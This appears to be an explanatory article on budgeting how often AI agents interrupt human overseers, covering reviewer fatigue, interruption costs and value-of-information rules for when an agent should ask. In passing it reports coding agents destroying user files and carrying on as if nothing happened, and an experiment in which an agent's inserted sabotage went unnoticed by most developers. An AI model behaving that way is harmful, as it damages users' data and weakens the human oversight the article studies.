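# Query budgets and the cost of human attention in agents that ask for help

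## Why human help is treated as a limited resource

A query budget limits how often an AI agent or a robot may stop and ask a person for help. Designers set such limits because people can answer only so many questions in a day and answer badly when tired. The subject draws on learning theory, where researchers count the questions a learner needs, and on robotics, where they count the machines one operator can look after. Lately it has also drawn on the engineering of software agents built from language models.

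Suppose a company runs 60 coding agents and has three engineers to answer their questions. Each agent picks up a ticket (a bug report or feature request), edits the code, runs the tests, and sometimes stops to ask a question, such as which of two database layouts the company prefers or whether it may delete an old table. An answer takes an engineer six minutes on average. If the engineers each work eight hours a day and do nothing else, they can answer 240 questions a day between them.

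The company is made up, but its proportions are plausible. In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's coding product Kiro, says a single engineer on her team might have up to 50 agents running at once. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI of three engineers, later seven, who merged about 1,500 proposed code changes in five months and wrote none of the code themselves.

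Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. An overseer is a person who answers an agent's requests for help or approval, such as the engineers in the company above. Learning theorists call this person a "mentor", and researchers who study how one player coaches another use "teacher". An agent makes a query each time it stops or signals to get an answer.

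Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their actions. The state is the agent's situation, which for a coding agent includes the current code, the ticket and the last test results. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as editing a file. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward is a number that scores the outcome (say 1 for a closed ticket and −1,000 for a wiped customer database), and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Asking for help is treated as another action. It slightly reduces the reward, leaves the code unchanged, and gives the agent information about what to do next.

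### Why an agent asks

Agents need query budgets because engineers can't settle every question before the work begins. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains that an ordinary program follows instructions written in advance, while a language-model agent works out its course of action as it goes, so nobody can list everything it might do before it starts.

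An agent may need to ask a question because a request is ambiguous, as when a ticket says "clean up the user table" and that could mean two different things, or because an action is high-stakes or irreversible. Kam uses Amazon's terms for product decisions, calling those that are easy to reverse two-way doors and those that are hard to reverse one-way doors, and the same distinction applies to an agent's actions. An agent that is unsure how to fix a bug can try something, watch the test fail and restore the file, but if it is equally unsure about a delete command, it should ask first. Reversible work can also justify a question, because an agent can waste a day on a misread request. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) includes this case among the reasons for human input.

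Anthropic examined why Claude Code, its coding agent, stops on its own, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Of these stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. These shares are rough because Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the reasons. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is roughly what a designer would want, although Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer would improve the decision, which is called the value of information.

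### Always asking and never asking

If each of the 60 agents took 500 actions a day and asked before every one, the engineers would have 30,000 requests to approve. At ten seconds each, that would take 83 hours a day, and the engineers have only 24. Asking only before irreversible actions could still fill all of that time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible. If that held for this fleet, the agents would make 240 requests a day, which would take 24 hours at six minutes each.

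Human help is also limited because engineers tire and make mistakes. If they didn't, asking about nearly everything would be the right policy, however long it took. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this with a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions to pass to a person. The guard was tested on 125 hand-labelled coding actions, most of them deliberately awkward. The penalty was 50 points for letting a forbidden action through and 1 point for escalating a safe one. The total penalty was lowest when the guard escalated almost everything.

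Turan then simulated a reviewer who is flawless for the first 25 requests and loses two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, reaching a floor of 20% at the 65th request. The safest setting escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. Both rates are very high because the guard was weak on cases this hard. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, because the experiment involved no human reviewers.

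For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results while arguing for an automated check in place of the prompts. The testers were also working in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which could well explain the low overall rate. It explains the drop within sessions less easily, since they had just as little to lose at the start.

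Ordinary users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A likely reason is that a plan is more informative. Per-command prompts dominate current products, and according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), they typically show little more than a raw command on a single line. Asking users to approve one plan may well get more scrutiny than asking them to approve fifty commands.

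When a system always asks for approval, many users also end up turning the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and a setting that lets them switch the prompts off altogether. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 158 of them incidents with confirmed harm. One agent, asked to delete a file named with a tilde, deleted the user's home directory, because the tilde is also shorthand for that directory. Among the cases where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was irreversible. The reports show how much harm an agent can do when it acts without asking, but not how often agents do harm, since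 people write reports when something has gone wrong. Many of the agents involved also had prompts or other guardrails.

In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. An agent that has misread a command isn't unsure about it, so a rule that tells it to ask when in doubt won't stop it. This is an argument for requiring agents to ask before certain types of action, however confident they are.

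The case for agents asking for very little help is strongest where mistakes are easy to correct. Lopopolo's team lets agents merge most changes without human review, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That seems right for code under version control with hundreds of internal users, but it would be a poor rule for a customer database.

### Three things called a budget

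The company has to set a limit between the extremes. The word "budget" is confusing here because people use it for three different limits.

The simplest is a fixed number of questions: each agent gets, say, 100, and when they are gone they are gone. Learning theorists more often mean a falling rate. If N(T) is the number of questions an agent has asked after T steps, they require that N(T)/T shrink towards zero as T grows, so that the agent asks about a smaller and smaller share of its steps, though it may never stop asking entirely. The people who pay the engineers mean a share of staff time. With n agents that each ask q questions a day, t hours per answer, and m engineers who work H hours a day, that share is

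u = (n × q × t) / (m × H).

If each of the 60 agents asks two questions a day, the engineers spend (60 × 2 × 0.1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5, or half, of their time answering. Suppose the company sets that as the limit, and consider three ways the agents might ask questions over 200 working days.

| Questions from each agent | At most 100 in total | Rate falls towards zero | At most half of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
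| Two a day throughout | Broken (400) | Broken | Kept (12 hours a day) |
| 20 a day for five days, then none | Kept (100) | Kept | Broken (120 hours a day in the first week) |
| Two a day for 50 days, then gradually fewer: one a day by day 100, one every two days by day 200 | Broken (about 238) | Kept | Kept (12 hours a day at most) |

The middle row is the most worrying because the engineers face five times more work than they have hours for, even though every agent stays within its allowance. New agents have the most to learn, so they ask the most in their first week, and all 60 started on the same Monday.

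The fixed number is stricter than the falling rate. Any agent that keeps to a fixed total will, over a long enough run, have a rate that falls towards zero, but the last row shows that an agent whose rate falls towards zero can still exceed any fixed total. Staff time is a separate matter because it depends on things no single agent controls. If the company doubles its fleet to 120 and each agent still asks two questions a day, u rises from one half to one.

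All three appear in practice, though they aren't always called budgets. Claude Code's automated check, which blocks risky commands, returns control to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This is a fixed number, though it counts blocks instead of questions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic observed this fall in the rate, but nobody imposed it. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday, 20% of the week, cleaning up poor code that the agents had written. The agents' output kept growing while the time set aside for clean-up stayed the same, so the team stopped doing this and automated most of the work.

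Foster's distinction between a limit and a budget applies to all of them. An operating system limits a program's memory and may kill the program if it exceeds the limit. A budget is something the agent reasons about, using more of it on a valuable goal and less as it runs low. An agent that knows it has three questions left can save them for decisions that are hard to reverse. If an outer layer enforces the cap and the agent can't see it, the agent may use its last question on a variable name.

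### From Simon to attention allocation

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that information consumes attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon added that the recipient bears most of the burden of a message. Similarly, a coding agent's question takes the agent almost no effort to send but takes six minutes of the engineer's time, so without a budget or a penalty for asking, nothing on the agent's side limits the number of questions.

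Under another test Simon proposed, a new information system relieves an organisation only if it takes in more than it puts out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An agent that asks twelve six-minute questions to complete a one-hour ticket fails this test, because it uses 72 minutes of human time to save 60. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells one of Simon's cautionary tales, about a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The office bought much faster printers, apparently without asking whether the officials could read any faster.

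Organisation theorists took up the idea. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien discuss control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives as ways firms steer their members' attention. Several 2026 works apply it to AI agents. Lopopolo calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource", and Turan describes oversight as a resource-allocation problem as well as a classification problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the length of the reviewers' queue as part of the design, arguing that if every action gets equal review, the burden grows as fast as the number of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve each step of a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of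 the action, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Foster, who calls the shift "From Commands to Attention Allocation", notes that a person can supervise one agent in detail but has to choose which ones to look at when there are hundreds.

The framing's weakness is that it makes attention sound like a stock of identical minutes. The political scientist Karl Deutsch raised a similar point on the 1971 panel with Simon. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch held that paying attention means noticing a thing, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response and learning from the result, and that all of this relies on memory. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who rely on automation for long enough lose the skills they need to check it. They wrote a position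 paper, and much of its evidence comes from automation other than agents. But if they are right, limiting questions only keeps the three engineers from wearing out their attention within the day. Even then, a year of only answering requests while the agents write all the code may leave them less able to answer well.

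## What a request costs the person who answers it

The company's six-minute figure covers only the time an engineer spends on the question itself. The question also takes up the engineer's attention before they open it and after they reply. The total demand on the engineer is easier to understand in five parts.

| Part | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | the agent sends its question | the engineer opens it |
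| Rebuilding context | the engineer opens it | the engineer understands the situation |
| Deciding | the engineer understands the situation | the engineer settles on an answer |
| Replying | the engineer settles on an answer | the reply goes out |
| Returning | the reply goes out | the engineer is back at the interrupted work |

The six minutes are the interaction time, which consists of the three middle parts. A log can record when the engineer opened the question and when the reply went out, but not when the engineer understood the question, so researchers mostly time these parts together or ask people how hard the work felt. It is also unclear when someone has fully returned to interrupted work, and at least one famous figure rests on a misunderstanding about this.

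### Noticing the question

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks to see how they responded to email and chat alerts. People switched to the message within 15 seconds for 71% of chat alerts and 41% of email alerts. Otherwise, they took seven to nine minutes on average to switch. For email alerts, they spent some of that time tidying up their work, and finished paragraphs about 50% faster than usual.

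People using agents spend attention watching for questions even when none comes. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of people waiting for AI agents, said they had to watch two things at once if they turned to other work, because the agent might finish, stall or ask for something at any moment.

The problem grows with the number of agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Microsoft developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Three at a time was typical, and the most anyone had run was not far above eight, apart from one developer who handed small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed input, and they lost track of which session was doing what. One, who runs five or six at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the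 machine or trying to redirect".

### Understanding and deciding

An engineer who opens a question has to work out what the agent has been doing. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of output for a single user task. At the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, that takes more than 13 minutes to read, twice the time the company allows for the whole question. So the engineer will skim or rely on the agent's summary.

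Reading a request is only preparation for judging it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that for every approval, the overseer has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, and then judge the next step as an expert would. People can save a lot of time by judging carelessly, but they may then miss problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work, most often because they barely reviewed the code.

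Better tools help with some parts of the work of answering a request more than others. Long and colleagues built a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents were waiting, and had 16 developers do matched coding tasks with and without them. With the tools, developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, handled one more agent at peak, and reported that keeping track took less effort. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting agents. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The pattern still makes sense, because a dashboard can show which agent is waiting and what it was doing, but the engineer still has to work out whether the old table is safe to delete.

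### Getting back to work

The best-known figure about interruptions is the 23 minutes it is said to take to refocus after one. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus* says it takes "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus" and credits Gloria Mark, who studies digital distraction there. People often cite a 2008 experiment by Mark as the source, but the figure isn't in that paper, as NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) points out.

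Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, followed 24 office workers with a stopwatch for more than 700 hours. The workers were interrupted during 57% of their stretches of work on a project. They resumed 77% of the interrupted work the same day, after 25 minutes and 26 seconds on average. With 36 people, the average was 23 minutes and 15 seconds. Mark showed that number on a slide in *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008) and repeated it in an interview for Gallup's *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*.

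Both averages measure how long people stayed away from a piece of work. In the 2005 study, people worked on an average of 2.26 other things before they came back, so much of the 25 minutes was useful work. The standard deviation was 55 minutes, so a few very long gaps probably pulled the average up. Workers also caused about half of the interruptions themselves. These findings don't support assuming that each question an agent asks takes 23 minutes of a person's time.

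In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German students, to answer a batch of emails as a personnel manager, with and without interruptions from a "supervisor" who phoned or sent chat messages about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 when left alone. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and rated their stress at about 9.3 on a 20-point scale, against 6.9 without interruptions. Answering routine emails from a fact sheet requires keeping little context in mind, so the experiment probably understates how much an interruption disrupts an engineer halfway through a difficult bug.

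Iqbal and Horvitz came closer to timing the return to work. After an alert, people took 8 to 10 minutes to go back to any window they had left. Getting back to where they had been took another 11 minutes after a chat alert or 16 after an email alert. Some of this delay was avoidable, because people who opened one message went on to read others. They also returned sooner to windows they could still see, so an agent's question should delay an engineer less if it opens in a small panel beside the work than if it covers the screen. The study had no uninterrupted comparison group, though, and people also switch windows without alerts.

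The popular figure for how long programmers take to recover from an interruption is 15 minutes. According to *Programmer Interrupted*, this number "gets tossed around" with less evidence behind it than exists for office workers. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed nearly 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. They counted a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more and measured "edit lag", the time from a programmer's return to the first change in the code. Edit lag was under a minute in only 10% of sessions and over half an hour in about 30%.

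Laboratory studies usually measure the time between someone's return to a task and their first click or keystroke, and find delays of a few seconds. Edit lag is much longer, partly because it includes reading and debugging that the programmer would have done anyway. The recordings also don't show whether a programmer stopped for a colleague's question or for lunch, so the study doesn't confirm the 15 minutes. It does show that programmers seldom pick up exactly where they left off. In a survey of 371 people, DeLine and Parnin (2010, *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*) found that programmers cope largely by leaving themselves notes. They have no time to do this if an agent demands an answer at once.

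### Putting a price on an interruption

If the cost depends so much on what a person is doing, a computer could try to estimate it from moment to moment. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, defined the expected cost of an interruption as

ECI = Σⱼ p(Aⱼ | E) × u(D, Aⱼ).

Here D is a kind of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent pop-up, and each Aⱼ is a state the person might be in, such as deep concentration or a chat with a colleague. E is what the computer can observe, including typing, calendar entries and sound in the room. The term u(D, Aⱼ) is how many dollars the person would pay to avoid that interruption in that state. If an engineer would pay one dollar to avoid a question when busy and nothing when free, and the computer estimates a 70% chance that the engineer is busy, the expected cost of the question is 70 cents.

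Horvitz and Apacible trained models on five hours of labelled activity from each of two people. The models picked the right cost level (low, medium or high) 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other. Always guessing the person's most common level would have scored 53% and 37%. When the researchers applied each person's model to the other, accuracy fell to 32% and 28%, which is worse than always guessing the most common level, so an agent that asks three engineers for help would probably need a separate model for each. *BusyBody*, a later system by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, learned by occasionally asking people whether they were busy. It reached 70% to 87% accuracy for four users, with only two levels to choose between.

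The dollar values also have a weakness because they come from people's own estimates. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people were largely unaware of how much time they spent after responding to an alert. People won't include time they haven't noticed in their estimates.

### When one request spoils the next answer

None of these measures includes the effect of a question on the answers that come after it. Turan's simulated reviewer, who is flawless for 25 requests and then tires, makes this effect explicit. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

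r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to slip.

An engineer at the company who does nothing but answer six-minute questions gets through 80 a day. Under the formula, an engineer with a capacity of 25 would answer about 52 of those correctly, an average reliability of 65%. At 40 questions a day, average reliability would be 94%, or about 38 right answers. The second 40 questions would therefore add only 14 right answers.

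An extra question early in a day like that gets a correct answer, but it pushes the later questions back one place. Forty of them each become two percentage points less likely to be answered correctly, which loses 0.8 of a right answer on average. An extra question at the end of the day doesn't affect the others, but it has only a one in five chance of a right answer. Either way, the extra question adds an average of 0.2 right answers to the day's total.

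Turan ran the simulation with three capacities, on the same 125 coding actions and with the same weak guard.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating at the best rate, whatever the reviewer's capacity, but capacity mattered more than the escalation rate. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, choosing the best rate cut the share of dangerous actions let through by 15 percentage points, and doubling the capacity to 50 cut it by another 20 points.

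Turan tested no people, so the capacity, the slope and the 20% floor are assumptions. Turan also decided alone which of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. When three language-model personas labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The nearest human evidence, Anthropic's test with planted commands, supports the downward slope, but those testers were far from perfect when fresh.

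Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from FALCON, a method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built for a system that classifies images and can hand any image to a human expert. Their expert warms up before tiring. If ρ is the number of cases the expert has handled and L the length of the session, accuracy first rises as

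w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / (ρ̂L))²

until ρ reaches ρ̂L, and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one of their examples the expert starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after a workload equal to 5% of the session, and then declines towards 70%. On this curve the first few answers are not the best ones, so an engineer who gets a question every few hours may never warm up.

FALCON also makes better use of the curve than Turan's guard, which applies the same threshold all day. FALCON considers each image together with the expert's workload so far, so it can save the expert for hard cases and rely more on the machine as the expert tires. In training, it is rewarded for each right answer and penalized if the expert's share of the cases strays outside a set range, such as 55% to 65%. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods that handed over the same share.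 But these experts were simulated too, and they recover only between sessions, not during breaks within one. The result shows that tracking fatigue helps if people tire in roughly this way, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

### Whether one number is enough

An average number of minutes per question may be good enough for deciding how many engineers to hire, as long as it includes the time they need to return to other work. Suppose an engineer spends six minutes answering a question and another four getting back to a half-finished review. The 120 questions a day that seemed to take half of the engineers' time would then take 20 of their combined 24 working hours.

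Time spent is a poor guide to whether an agent should interrupt a particular engineer now. Interrupted people in Mark's experiment finished sooner, so measured by time alone the interruptions were a benefit. The researchers found the strain only by asking about it. In Turan's model, a question takes six minutes whenever it arrives, but the harm it does to other answers depends on how many are still to come.

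A designer could combine the cost of the engineer's time and the expected damage from worse answers later in the day into a single dollar figure. That figure would rise with each question the engineer answers, but nobody has yet measured how fast. Until someone does, the company would do better to track two figures separately for each engineer, the average minutes per question and the number of questions already answered that day.

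## When a question is worth its cost

An agent that knows a question will take six minutes of an engineer's time still can't tell whether to ask it. It also needs to estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects its decision to turn out with an answer than without one, before subtracting the cost of asking. The idea comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book on the economics of sampling, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked how much it should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The spy's report is worth money only because the company might bid differently after reading it. Likewise, an engineer's answer is worth having only if it might change what the agent does.

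### Calculating the value of an answer

Let θ stand for a way things might be, such as "nobody needs this folder". The agent's belief b gives each θ a probability b(θ), and U(θ, a) is a number for how good the result of action a would be if θ were true. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a) ],

where the sum runs over every θ. Now suppose the agent is considering a question q with possible answers y₁, y₂ and so on. After answer yᵢ it would update its belief to bᵢ and choose the best action again. It doesn't yet know which answer it will get, so it averages over them:

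V⁺(b, q) = Σᵢ p(yᵢ | q, b) × V(bᵢ).

The agent should ask a question q if its value of information, VoI(q) = V⁺(b, q) − V(b), exceeds its cost c.

Suppose one of the company's agents finds an old folder and is 90% sure that nobody needs it. Deleting a useless folder saves 10 minutes of an engineer's time, deleting a needed one means 200 minutes of rebuilding, and leaving the folder alone has a value of zero. Deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so without an answer the agent should leave the folder, and V(b) = 0. With a perfectly reliable answer, the agent would delete the folder in the 90% case and leave it in the 10% case, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The answer is therefore worth 9 minutes, so a six-minute question is worth asking.

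If rebuilding a needed folder takes only 20 minutes, deleting without asking is worth 9 − 2 = 7 minutes. A perfect answer still raises that to 9, a gain of only 2 minutes, so the agent should delete the folder without asking.

The 9 minutes would be the same if the mistake wasted 2,000 minutes or two million. An agent that can't ask should leave such a folder alone, so the answer only gives it the chance to tidy up. So the danger of an action doesn't always make a question worth asking. Questions are worth the most when doing nothing also has serious consequences, for example if the folder is blocking a release.

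Real engineers also give wrong answers. The next table includes the average reliability of the simulated reviewer who tires, which is 94% over a 40-question day and 65% over an 80-question day. It assumes the agent knows how reliable the engineer is.

| How often the engineer is right | Value of asking if a mistake costs 200 | Value of asking if a mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
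| 94% | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 65% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros appear where no answer would change the agent's decision. With a 65% reliable engineer, the agent should leave the dangerous folder alone even after a "yes", and delete the low-stakes one even after a "no". Lecture notes for University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, also state that information has no value if it leaves the decision unchanged, and that the value of perfect information is the upper limit. If the agent acted on every "yes", asking this engineer about the dangerous folder would leave the agent about a minute worse off on average than never asking, before counting the engineer's time.

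Information can't hurt an agent that interprets answers correctly, because the agent can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture slides, gives as a basic theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better if the evidence might change your decision. So only the cost of asking stops an ideal agent from asking about everything.

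### Confidence thresholds and information gain

Many agents follow a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but no single threshold is right for both folders. The agent is 90% sure about each, so it asks about both with a threshold of 95% and about neither with a threshold of 85%. If a question takes six minutes, the agent should ask about the dangerous folder when it is between 60% and 97% sure that nobody needs it, and about the other folder only when it is between 60% and 70% sure. Below 60%, it should leave either folder alone without asking, because the expected saving from a possible ten minutes is less than the six minutes the question takes.

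Another rule is to ask the question with the greatest expected information gain, which means the one that should reduce the agent's uncertainty the most. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, H(b), which is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when it is evenly split between two possibilities. The expected information gain is

H(b) − Σᵢ p(yᵢ | q, b) × H(bᵢ).

A perfect answer about either folder yields 0.47 bits, so this rule doesn't distinguish between them either. It can also favour useless questions. If the agent thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to have created the folder, asking which of them did yields a full bit, even if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does.

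Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) show in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that the value of information becomes information gain when asking is free and the agent's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an agent whose only task is to work out what the user means.

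One advantage of information gain is that nobody has to put a number on how bad it would be to lose a folder. Designers can also restrict it to questions that matter. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, but its agent asks in response to a failed tool call (an attempt to use a program or service), when it clearly lacks something it needs.

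### Testing the rule in four domains

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the rule to agents built on the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model writes down a probability for each possibility, proposes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and estimates how each possible answer would change those probabilities. It then asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, or acts if none is worth its cost.

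The researchers used four tasks. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to pick one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the flight task, it saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details from the requests, so the agent might have to buy "a t-shirt" without knowing the size or colour.

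They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking until confidence passed a threshold, and prompting the model to ask when it needed to. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and compared the rule with whichever setting did best. This comparison is demanding because a designer wouldn't know the best setting in advance. By their own count, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

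In one of these, the combined animal and medical game with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. But an agent that asked up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40, since the low cost gave it little reason to stop. When each question cost 0.05, that agent's score fell to 6.00. The best fixed number of questions was then ten, which scored 8.30, and the rule scored 9.10.

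The researchers also tried a wider range of costs with Gemini.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The last row is the most informative because the agent did worse than one that never asks. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects a net gain, so on average it can't do worse than never asking. This agent must therefore have overestimated what its questions would achieve. These errors didn't matter much when the burden of asking was small, but the company can't assume that its own burden will be small.

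Letting the model decide for itself whether to ask worked less well. The GPT-4.1 agent with the simple prompt scored 10.26, compared with 14.14 for the rule. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer questions as they spent more effort on reasoning. The extra reasoning seemed to go into writing a better answer to the question as the model had already interpreted it.

### Testing it in a simulated kitchen

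Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their version of the rule REVOIR. They tested it on ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose preferences were among the examples in its prompt and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to ask good questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

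REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Since an agent that asks more should know at least as much, some of REVOIR's lead probably comes from how it uses the answers. It keeps an explicit list of guesses about the user's preferences, and the researchers found that updating each part of that list separately helped substantially. Without example users in its prompt, REVOIR scored 50% to 51%, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

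The experiment is a weak test of the trade-off with human time, because the researchers set the cost of a question at 0.0005 on a scale where a perfect meal scores 1. REVOIR kept asking until the expected benefit of another question was almost zero, and a real engineer would want it to stop much sooner.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Sometimes the agent can act and let the user correct it. Suppose deleted folders go to a recycling bin and restoring one takes 2 minutes. A mistake now wastes 2 minutes instead of 200, so a perfect answer saves an average of only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes, and almost no question is worth asking. The user's reaction still shows the agent whether it was right, and the user only has to respond in the 10% of cases where something is wrong.

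REVOIR accounts for this by adding the expected benefit of a correction, minus its cost, to the value of acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous trivia questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. In one setup the agent's answer ended the conversation, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. The table gives averages per conversation for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the first two rules, it uses the setting with the lowest cost for long messages.

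| Rule | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when the user can correct it | Corrections | Answer score, final / correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information (REVOIR) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.52 / 0.54 |

The scores hardly differ. Answering straight away scored 0.49, and a model that had seen the reference answer scored only 0.62. REVOIR's advantage was that it took less of the user's time, with 3.9 questions and corrections in total against about 10 for information gain. But this saving depended on the setting. When long messages were penalized most heavily, REVOIR asked only 1.9 questions to begin with, and allowing corrections raised the total to 2.2.

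The argument for acting first depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If the user notices a wrongly deleted folder before the bin empties only half the time, the average time lost per mistake is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 200 = 101 minutes. The agent should then leave the folder alone unless it can ask, and the question is worth 9 minutes again. In the trivia experiment, the simulated user checked every answer, which few engineers have time to do.

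### When the agent is confidently wrong

The agent calculates the value of information from its own beliefs, so an error in those beliefs carries over into the calculated value. *Value of information four examples*, a LessWrong post, notes that decision analysis usually assumes a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased.

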